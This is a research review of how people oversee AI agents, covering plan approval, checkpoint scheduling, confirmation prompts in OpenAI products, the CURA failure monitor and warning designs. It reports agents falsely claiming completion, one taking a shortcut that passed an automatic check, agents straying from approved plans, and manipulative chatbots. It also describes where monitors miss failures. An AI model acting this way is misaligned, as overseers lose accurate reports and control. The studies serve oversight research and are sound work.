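The experiment can't properly test this explanation because all six plans were tidy. Researchers would have to put the same flaw into a tidy plan and an untidy one. People may also trust an agent by default when the money isn't theirs and a correct result earns them a five-pence bonus. Claude Code users, who are working on their own projects, reject 39% of plans. In the experiment, people who knew automatic assistants better were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct (a correlation of −0.195).

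### What the experiment shows about halts

The interface had no button for stopping the task, and answering "no" to the trust question didn't stop it either. The experiment therefore can't measure how often people fail to stop a task when they should.

The TV repair task came closest to testing whether people would stop an agent. The last step of its plan was to notify the user, but the agent had no tool for that. In the example He and colleagues give, it booked the same repair a second time. A person approving each action should have refused the second booking, but could only approve it, comment or substitute another action. With the original plan, 42% of results were correct when people approved each action and 44% when they didn't.

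Agents have improved so much since GPT-3.5 that its success rates no longer indicate how well current agents perform. The finding that people trusted flawed plans as much as good ones depends less on the model and may well still hold. Better agents will write fewer flawed plans, but the research on rare targets suggests that people will then be more likely to miss those that remain.

Participants also couldn't revise the plan once the agent had started. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a research interface that allows such revisions. Many of its users chose to run one step at a time because the results helped them improve the rest of the plan.

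### Later studies of advance approval

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 spreadsheet users work with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with a plan mode and once without. In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then proposed a plan that people could edit or run in part. Fourteen people praised being able to edit the plan directly, but only two did so. In total, ten people changed the first plan, including those who did so through the chat.

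The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode, which fits He and colleagues' finding that involving people in planning did little to improve results. But Kumar's participants preferred plan mode and felt more in control, whereas He's participants lost confidence when they were involved in planning. The agent's questions may explain the difference, since 37% of people's new requirements in plan mode came from answering a question and only 7% from seeing the plan. The spreadsheet tasks, such as making a budget or choosing a film, had no single right answer, so the study doesn't show whether people would have caught a mistake.

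*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared an interface that worked step by step with one that divided the task into phases. People felt more confident and more in control with either interface than with an ordinary chat, but they disagreed about whether they wanted to see the plan first. According to Kumar and colleagues, people did no better at the task.

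Permission rules are another way to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote four rules before a simulated day of 18 agent actions with participants who approved actions as they came up. The rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). This figure comes from an early sample with only 16 rule writers, though the main result was similar. Writing rules differs from approving a plan, but both require people to foresee what the agent might do, and people in this study did better when they could see the action itself.

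### When the plan stands in for the work

Some developers go further and use the plan to judge work that the agent has already finished. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 and cite five who treated the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent had done. One read only the plan, objected if anything in it seemed wrong, and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another found checking every step too slow and instead wrote detailed specifications and task lists for the agent to follow.

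Not everyone worked this way, and one developer approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which leave less room for the work to depart from the plan. The interviews show that the habit exists, but they don't show how often errors are missed because of it.

The habit is safe only if agents do what their plans say. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and test the fix. They scored compliance as:

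compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code and fixes it but skips both tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

Compliance varied by model, with GPT-5 mini usually skipping the step of reproducing the bug. Compliance was also 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful fixes. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so it matters which plan people approve. These plans were general instructions built into the agent, and a model might follow a specific plan from its user more closely or less closely. The compliance score also doesn't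 measure whether the agent did a phase well.

User reports suggest that agents commonly depart from the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies reports of agent failures and finds 763 (11.5%) in which the agent departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and 117 (1.8%) in which the plan itself was unexpected, for instance needlessly complicated. On these figures, someone who approved a plan and then stopped watching would miss the more common problem. But bad plans may be underreported, because people may not notice a plausible one, and if they correct one before the agent starts, they have no failure to report.

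Some developers keep the plan in view while the agent works, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). One writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may change, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. This gives the developer something to compare each step with, much as the ledger does by repeating the user's restriction.

When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how closely to supervise the work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that one approval option switches to auto mode, while another has the user review each edit. It advises users to include a step in the plan that requires their approval again before the agent publishes anything or sends it outside.

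## Choosing the moments at which an agent must pause

A user can have the agent ask again before it publishes anything, but somebody still has to decide where the other pauses go. At a forced pause, the software stops the agent until some time has passed or a person has acted. Frequent pauses cause approval fatigue, but if pauses are rare, an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* (2026) and calculate which pauses take the least time. Other designers tie pauses to the kind of action, to choices the user hasn't made, or to signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour.

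### What people do when they find a mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip, filling a grocery cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When people checked only at the end, they mostly went through the same four stages. They confirmed whether the final screen matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step.

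In the travel task, for example, the agent logged that it had clicked July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A user who discovers the mismatch after the agent has booked flights and restaurants will lose most of that work.

People reached the correction stage in 33 of 40 trials. In five trials, they failed to identify an error. Three of those were in the cooking game Overcooked, where people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, and one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

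### Weighing a check against a late discovery

The model uses four quantities. C is the time a person needs to confirm that the work so far is right, D is the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, and R is the time the agent needs to redo one step. The fourth, p, is now the probability that the agent gets a step right. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

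T(i, j) = C + p^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × D + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step j, using the best schedule for what remains. The first term is the time the check takes, and the second covers the case where every step since the last check was right. The sum covers the cases with an error, where the first wrong step, m, can be any step from i + 1 to j. In each case, the person inspects m − i steps to find the error, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and the work continues from the last correct step, m − 1.

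The program starts at the final step, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier point. The time a person needs to explain the correction doesn't affect the schedule, because they have to explain it wherever they find the error. In the full model, each step can have its own probability and times.

In an example task with six steps, the agent takes 60 seconds per step and gets each step right 90% of the time. A check takes 20 seconds, and inspecting a step takes 5 seconds.

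When the person checks every step, each check takes 20 seconds. One time in ten, they also spend 5 seconds inspecting the step and 60 seconds waiting for the agent to redo it, which brings the average to 26.5 seconds per check. Because the redone step can fail too, the average time is 26.5 / 0.9, or 29.4 seconds per step and 177 seconds for the task.

If the agent pauses for a check after every second step, there is a 10% chance that the first of the two steps was wrong, in which case inspection takes 5 seconds and redoing the work takes 120. There is a 9% chance that only the second was wrong, in which case inspection takes 10 seconds and redoing the work takes 60. The first round takes 20 + 0.1 × 125 + 0.09 × 70, or 38.8 seconds. Checking the redone work raises this to 46.1 seconds per pair of steps, or 138 seconds for the task.

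With a single check at the end, the agent gets all six steps right only 53% of the time, and if the first step was wrong it has to redo all six.

| Checks | Expected time added to the first run |
|---|---|
| After every step | 177 s |
| After steps 2, 4 and 6 (the calculated points) | 138 s |
| After steps 3 and 6 | 140 s |
| Only at the end | 183 s |

In the model, moving the next check whenever the person finds an error would save one more second. Two checks are nearly as good as three, so the exact positions hardly matter here. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules with randomly placed checks, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks.

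The agent's reliability matters much more. If the agent got 99% of steps right, a single check at the end would add 35 seconds, while any schedule with two checks would add at least 40. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed checks after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when it was right 99% of the time.

### The experiment with 48 people

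Zhou and colleagues then compared the calculated checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person tried both schedules on each kind of task and also did one trial without an error. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and placed each error early, in the middle or late.

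Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with the check at the end. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. The calculated checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check because they had fewer steps to think about.

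Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the calculated checks and seven preferred the single check. Most (77%) disagreed that the pauses disrupted their work. Some wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, although the agent often failed at it.

Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks would only take time. But an agent with the same accuracy at every step makes its first error early more often than late, which favours the calculated checks. The experiment shows that some intermediate checks beat none for an error-prone agent, but participants didn't try a check after every step or at an arbitrary halfway point. The evidence that the calculated positions are best comes from the simulations.

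### What a schedule based on time leaves out

Suppose step three of the six-step task sends an email. The calculated schedule checks after steps two and four, so the person discovers a wrong recipient only after the email has gone. The model counts this as a minute or two of redoing. Under the cost rule for a single halt, an email that nobody can take back would justify stopping the agent even at a small risk. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest counting money, distress and risk as well as the time needed to redo a step, and making checks compulsory for high-stakes actions. Those checks would have to come before the action, whereas the model's checks come after a step is finished.

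The model also assumes that a person who checks the steps will find any error in them. Once the person approves a checkpoint, the model treats all earlier steps as correct, and any later search starts from there. If the person missed an error before that point, nothing in the schedule prompts them to check those steps again. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, because Zhou and colleagues report times and preferences but not how often participants missed an error.

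Another difficulty is that careless checking would make checks less frequent if the schedule learns from experience, as Zhou and colleagues propose. Suppose the software starts with an estimate equivalent to nine correct steps out of ten. After 40 more steps without a reported error, the estimate rises to 49 out of 50, or 98%, and the checks become rarer. The estimate would rise by the same amount if the agent had made errors in those steps and the person had missed them.

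Better agents have the same effect legitimately. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks, taking about 19 actions per task. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, its accuracy would be about 98.8% per step, close to the level at which the model puts its only check at the end. In the staff survey case, a schedule based on step accuracy would bring in the operator only after the managers had received the file.

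### Pausing before actions with outside effects

Product designers usually choose these moments by the kind of action instead. OpenAI trained Operator, its web agent from January 2025, to ask before it finalises anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, on 100 prompts resembling everyday use, the agent without this safeguard made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

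According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. The reduction in harm also depends on how users answer. If the agent asks in 92% of cases and users refuse half of the mistaken actions they are asked about, confirmations prevent 46% of the mistakes. To prevent 90%, users would have to catch 98% of the mistakes they were asked about, and people did much worse than that in the experiments on approval prompts described earlier. The system card doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the 90% figure.

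The 92% is also hard to judge without knowing how often Operator asked needlessly.

When OpenAI repeated the test on a later version of Operator, the agent asked in 94% of cases, including every financial transaction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 91.0% for Operator's successor and calls this an underestimate. The successor asked in 99.9% of cases involving high-stakes messages and 100% of those involving payments or changes to permissions, so most of the times it failed to ask presumably involved less serious actions.

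Operator had two further safeguards. It refused some tasks outright, such as banking transactions, and did so in 94% of test cases. On sensitive sites such as email services, it also used "watch mode", which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode starts when the agent uses its browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task. Watch mode helps address the problem of agents continuing because a distracted user hasn't objected. It can establish that someone is present, but a user who moves the mouse now and then without paying attention would presumably still count as active.

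In the staff survey case, such a rule would pause the agent at the right moment, step seven, but the prompt still wouldn't reveal the problem.

OpenAI's current personal agents, called Dots, follow similar rules but leave more room for the user's preferences. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that Dots come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and that users can add their own. When a Dot does background research on its own initiative, it has read-only tools, so it can't send messages or change anything in an app. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given but still checked before important actions.

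Payments through ChatGPT Wallet have a stricter rule. Every purchase requires a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). With Operator, the model had to recognise when to ask, whereas this check doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The rule applies only to Wallet purchases, however. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that a Dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on a shop's website, and advises users to tell it that a budget is not permission to spend.

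Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance. Business customers can already adjust approvals similarly. Their agents need a person's approval by default for actions that change data, but whoever builds the agent can change this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Like other permission rules, these exceptions require people to foresee what the agent will propose.

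### Pausing when the user has a choice to make

An agent can also make a choice the user would have wanted to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blind user who asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several products tie for the lowest price but differ in flavour and rating. An ordinary agent picks one, and the user may never learn there were others.

Peng and colleagues studied a week of everyday agent use by four blind and low-vision people. Of the requests the agent could carry out, 19% left out necessary details and another 13% had several equally valid answers. They then built Morae, an agent that checks at every step for choices the user may need to make. It generates questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its own earlier actions. If it can't answer an important question, it pauses and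 presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

On 256 tasks, Morae detected necessary pauses better than both Operator and a model that was only told to look for them. In a study with ten blind and low-vision users, participants completed more tasks and made choices that better matched their preferences with Morae than with Operator or an agent that never paused.

This rule suits decisions about taste, where only the user knows the answer. It is less useful against mistakes, because the agent has to notice that something is uncertain, and an agent that confidently misreads a date won't. The director's request to share the survey results wasn't ambiguous either, so Morae would probably not have paused there.

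### An alarm from the agent's behaviour

Kumar and colleagues built a monitor, CURA, that doesn't rely on an agent to notice its own problems. They tested it on an agent that solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks. In 64 of the 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had completed the task. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a way to declare failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

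The agent's claims of success were almost useless as evidence. It claimed completion 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. Without knowing what the agent claimed, a user could already have expected success 80.3% of the time. But the agent had often written about its difficulties while working. In one failed run, it noted that it had "been going in circles" and then reported that the task was done.

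CURA collects such signs from outside. At each step it combines six measurements, including how often the agent writes phrases like "not working", how much text it produces and how unusual the next screen looks. It compares each one with its normal level and adds them up to a score S, which is high when the step looks like trouble. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, then keeps a running total W:

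W at this step = the larger of 0 and (W at the previous step + S − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Because W can't fall below zero, a long smooth start can't offset later trouble. For example, with a threshold of 17, a single odd step with a score of 3 adds only 2.5, and a few normal steps remove it. If the agent gets stuck and scores 2.5 at every step, W rises by 2 each time and the alarm sounds at the ninth step.

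Kumar and colleagues use only successful runs to set the threshold. They choose a false-alarm budget, which is the share of successful runs that the monitor may interrupt. Starting with a very high threshold, they lower it as long as a statistical test can establish that the false-alarm rate is within the budget. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. With 100 successful runs and a budget of 10%, a threshold would pass the test with at most four false alarms. This margin explains why the actual rates are lower than the budgets.

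| False-alarm budget | Successful runs interrupted | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

d′ is between 1.3 and 1.4 in all three rows, so a larger budget mainly relaxes the criterion. At the 10% budget, there would be about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones over the 361 tasks. If only one task in twenty failed, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

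Kumar and colleagues measured the 31-step warning back from the end of the run, so it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the agent did something irreversible. If an agent deletes the wrong folder at step ten and then spends fifty steps trying to restore it, an alarm raised right after the deletion would still count as about fifty steps of warning.

The monitor works best when an agent struggles visibly. At the 10% budget, it detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, and its behaviour looked the same as in a successful run. The staff survey would be a failure of this kind. The threshold also needs recalibrating when the agent changes, since the false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues replaced the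 model that wrote the plans.

Stopping the agent at every alarm would have reduced the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some interrupted runs would have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues therefore used the alarm to call in a stronger AI model, which could send the agent a correction or make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks with a 20% budget, the alarm sounded in 38 and the agent solved 23. Giving all 70 to the stronger planner from the start also solved 23. Nobody has tested whether a person who gets the same alarm would find the problem in time.

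### Who answers for the approval

Even when an agent pauses at the right moment, the person deciding whether it should continue may not be able to judge. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) criticise developers for treating that person as the safety mechanism. They quote OpenAI, which told users of ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", citing permission requests and the ability to interrupt. OpenAI had used almost the same words when it launched Operator.

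Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to add ways to intervene first, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. If the agent then causes harm, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

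The main example comes from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result passed the researchers' automatic check. Someone asked to confirm the result would have seen a plausible number. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

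A pause might be more useful if it showed the person a plot like one that a researcher in the same laboratory made for another task, of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so an expert can see within seconds if the two lines fail to alternate. The plot would not reveal an error that shifted every label by one video frame.

These observations show how a person can approve a result without noticing an error in it, but not how often that happens or how often users get the blame. The researchers were also reviewing finished runs, not deciding whether to stop a live one. The objection is strongest when the prompt leaves out information that matters, as in the staff survey. But if an agent asks to send an email to the wrong person and shows the address, the user can spot the mistake, and it seems fair to expect them to read the address.

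Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Companies came closest to replying in their submissions to a US government consultation, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) summarise in an international report on AI safety priorities. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity acknowledged approval fatigue. Fewer prompts would give users more time for each decision, but not the information they are missing.

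OpenAI's rule for purchases illustrates the remaining disagreement. Requiring a fingerprint makes it harder to approve a payment by accident, and Engadget reports that it creates a clear record that could help in a dispute. But if the Dot bought the wrong thing, that record would prove the user approved the purchase, even if the screen never showed them what was wrong with it.

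## Pauses that require an answer before work continues

A user can give a fingerprint without thinking about the purchase it authorises, but other pauses are meant to make people think. At step seven of the staff survey task, the software could keep the approve button inactive for ten seconds, which would give the operator time to look at the file but no reason to. A warning that the file contains staff comments, which the operator has to click away, would give them a reason. The software could also ask which employees a reader might identify from the file, and wait for an answer that gives some sign that the operator has looked.

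Researchers call these pauses cognitive forcing when they make a person think before accepting an AI output. Experiments so far suggest that the content of the question matters more than having to answer one.

### From medicine to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

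The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Some participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong recommendations) more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and often found them frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its approval screen by user ratings might therefore reject the version that prevents the most mistakes.

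The waiting condition in Buçinca's study doesn't show what a delay would do on an approval prompt. Participants waited before they saw the recommendation, so they had time to form their own view. An operator at an approval prompt has already read what the agent wants to do and can look at another window until the button becomes active. In the research on rare targets described earlier, slowing people down didn't help them find more targets.

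A delay may be more useful if it also directs attention. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on security dialogs designed to draw attention to a risk. Designs that temporarily blocked the risky choice made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Because these dialogs combined a delay with a cue about where to look, the result can't be attributed to the delay alone.

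### Two kinds of question about a plan

A study by He and colleagues found that people who approve a plan without being asked any questions often trust flawed plans as much as sound ones. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions help by giving 214 people in the UK and the US five writing tasks, such as summarising a council meeting. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft that followed it. Participants rated how ready both were to use, answered any questions assigned to their group, then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback.

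Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw. In one task, the participant had to report to a design team on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviewers complained that notes failed to sync or that reminders disappeared. Step five of the six-step plan was to emphasise commonly cited positives, so the draft described a largely positive experience.

Of the 214 participants, 45 answered questions about the plan's assumptions. They picked at least one step and either chose the assumptions behind it from a short list or wrote their own. For the flawed fifth step, one option was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important," and the other was that a balanced view would be more persuasive.

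Another 50 participants answered "what if" questions. They chose the most critical step in the plan, then answered "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in a few words. They could answer "No impact". A third group of 59 answered the assumption questions and then the "what if" questions. None of the questions had a right answer. The remaining 60 participants only clicked a button to proceed.

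The draft in this experiment was already finished, so participants never had to decide whether to stop a running agent. They counted as overreliant if their feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft.

### What the questions changed

These are the comparisons between groups that reached statistical significance:

| Measure | Result | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on flawed plans | Lower with assumption questions than with "what if" questions | V = 0.19 | 0.008 |
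| Correct feedback, all plans | More often with assumption questions than with "what if" questions | V = 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Changed readiness rating | More often with assumption questions than with none | V = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Changed readiness rating | More often with assumption questions than with "what if" questions | V = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mental demand of the questions | Lower with assumption questions than with both kinds | r = 0.12 | 0.01 |
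| Helpfulness of the questions | Higher with both kinds than with assumption questions | r = 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Higher with both kinds than with "what if" questions | r = 0.10 | 0.01 |

Cramér's V and r both measure the strength of a difference, with 0 meaning none. For two groups of similar size in which people miss about half the flaws, a V of 0.19 means a gap of about 19 percentage points. That would be a useful improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the test appears to count 285 judgments of flawed plans as independent, although they came from 95 people.

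Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions, just a "Proceed" button. So the main analysis shows that assumption questions were better than "what if" questions, but not that either was better than the button.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to reverse the main result. It reports accuracy of 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both kinds, 52% with none and 58% with "what if" questions. It also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted result. The most likely explanation is that these figures are error rates mislabeled as accuracy, in which case assumption questions reduced errors from 52% to 33%. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction, and the difference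 is significant in one of their tests (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33).

People given assumption questions also rejected the fewest sound plans, though the groups didn't differ significantly on this. If the pattern is real, the questions helped people tell good plans from bad ones rather than just making them more suspicious.

The changed ratings are less informative because a change could go in either direction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant after adjusting for personal characteristics. People who knew AI tools well or scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less likely to change their ratings.

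Overall workload on the tasks didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). Assumption questions therefore seem to avoid the tradeoff that Buçinca and colleagues found, at least over five tasks.

### Why questions about assumptions did better

Ghosh and colleagues argue that assumptions are easy to find because each step of a plan already contains some. A person can look at the step about emphasising positives and ask whether the design team wants that. To answer a "what if" question, however, they have to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences through to the draft.

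The wording of the "what if" question may also have hindered the participants. Asking what happens if a step fails suggests that the step should succeed. Someone who picks the fifth step may correctly reply that the report would sound less positive, but not consider that it should. Participants who pick a different step may never think about the fifth.

But besides calling for different types of thinking, the two kinds of question differed in how they were written and answered. A language model wrote assumption questions for each step and supplied answers to choose from, while the "what if" questions were the same for every plan and needed a written reply. The option about team confidence nearly points out the flaw, so part of the benefit may come from that hint. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare tailored "what if" questions with tailored assumption questions.

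Neither kind of question is well suited to revealing omissions. The plan for summarising the council meeting, for example, left out the follow-up actions the mayor needed. All the questions were about steps in the plan, so a participant could answer them thoughtfully and still not notice what was missing.

Answering both kinds didn't reduce overreliance further. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second set of questions divided people's attention too much, which fits the higher mental demand this group reported. The "what if" questions always came second, so they may also have distracted people from a doubtful assumption they had just noticed.

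Even so, people found the combination most helpful. Their ratings of "what if" questions and assumption questions didn't differ significantly, although according to the paper's summary, users preferred "what if" questions. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, six preferred assumption questions and four preferred "what if" questions.

People may have judged the questions partly by how hard they had to think. Interviewees said the "what if" questions made them think in more depth, and one called them "more mental work than I expected". Thinking harder can feel like checking more carefully, much as Dissanayake's programmers felt thorough after general checks that couldn't expose the defect.

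### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that stay on screen

A warning requires less of the user than a question does. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of warning in a study of 303 people. Each person used AI agents for three everyday or professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing ways to travel. They didn't know that the agents had been compromised and would give them manipulated results.

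One group saw a single notice at the start. Another saw an icon and a short warning next to every response from the agent. The third group saw a dialog box whenever the agent's output was suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing. After the tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

| Warning | Noticed a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
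| Warning next to every response | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% |

These rates include people who answered "unsure". A stricter measure counts only those who could also describe what was wrong. With the single notice, the weakest warning, 8.6% perceived a problem and 2.7% identified it correctly. These are the paper's headline figures, but across all participants 14.1% perceived a problem. The paper also gives 17.2% for the interrupting alert, which seems to be the rate of correct identification, though the paper doesn't label it consistently.

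The single notice did badly partly because only 24% of people remembered seeing it. The difference between the other two warnings is much less certain and could easily be due to chance. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, but according to its results tables, 12 of the 60 people given the permanent warning noticed a problem, compared with 15 of the 60 given the alert.

The alert interrupted people because something looked suspicious, but three-quarters of them still reported nothing unusual afterwards. Every task involved a compromised agent, so the study can't show how often the same warnings would make people doubt a sound result.

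The alert helped more on some tasks than others. Compared with the single notice, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for comparing travel options and from 9.3% to 15% for handling email. If the 60 people were spread evenly over the tasks, 15% is three people out of 20.

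Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can reread a cover letter in a minute, but checking a travel comparison means looking up the prices again. Li and colleagues didn't measure this effort, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An alert on step seven of the staff survey task would presumably help more if it came with a list of department sizes.

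### How a warning can raise trust

People who saw the permanent warning or the alert but still missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterward. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warning as evidence that somebody had designed the system carefully and was watching for trouble.

This inference is reasonable for many safety features. A working smoke alarm that stays silent is a good reason to feel safer in a building. But the permanent warning appeared next to every response, so people couldn't use it to identify the wrong ones. The alert did mark a suspicious result, but a person who acknowledged it and found nothing may have concluded that the danger had passed.

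Ratings of how pleasant the platform was follow the same pattern. People who noticed a problem gave similar ratings with all three warnings, from 3.86 to 3.96. Among those who missed it, the average was 4.12 with the single notice, 4.30 with the permanent warning and 4.59 with the alert. Li and colleagues take the high rating for the alert as a sign that users appreciate a useful interruption, but the highest ratings came from people who missed the problem despite the alert.

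The study doesn't establish that the warnings caused the rise in trust. An agent can also gain trust by appearing to finish a task well, and people who noticed nothing had just watched three tasks that seemed to go well. Still, the study suggests that designers shouldn't count users' trust or satisfaction as evidence that a warning works.

### The same warning with and without an answer

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether an alert works better if people have to answer it, which Li and colleagues didn't test. They used a chatbot, not an agent that acts by itself. The 150 participants, split into five groups of 30, planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points, for instance by praising the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels.

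In two of the groups, a separate program monitored the conversation for manipulation. When it detected any, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the message. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before the conversation could continue, though any reply was accepted.

People followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions when there was no warning, 53.7% with the dismissible warning, and 63.0% with the required reply. Only the reduction with the dismissible warning was statistically significant. Half of the people without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning.

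Requiring a reply may have made no difference rather than done harm, but a large benefit is unlikely. A 95% interval calculated from the published averages puts the difference between the two warnings between about 1 point in favour of the required reply and 20 points against it. The paper doesn't report whether people with warnings rejected more of the chatbot's good suggestions. If they did, some of the improvement would be due to general caution.

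Poonsiriwong and colleagues suspect that writing a reply distracted people from the message itself, or led them to justify what they already wanted to do, but they didn't test either explanation. How often the warnings appeared may also have mattered. Based on the published detection rates, each person got about 13 warnings over 28 chatbot messages, about four of them at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

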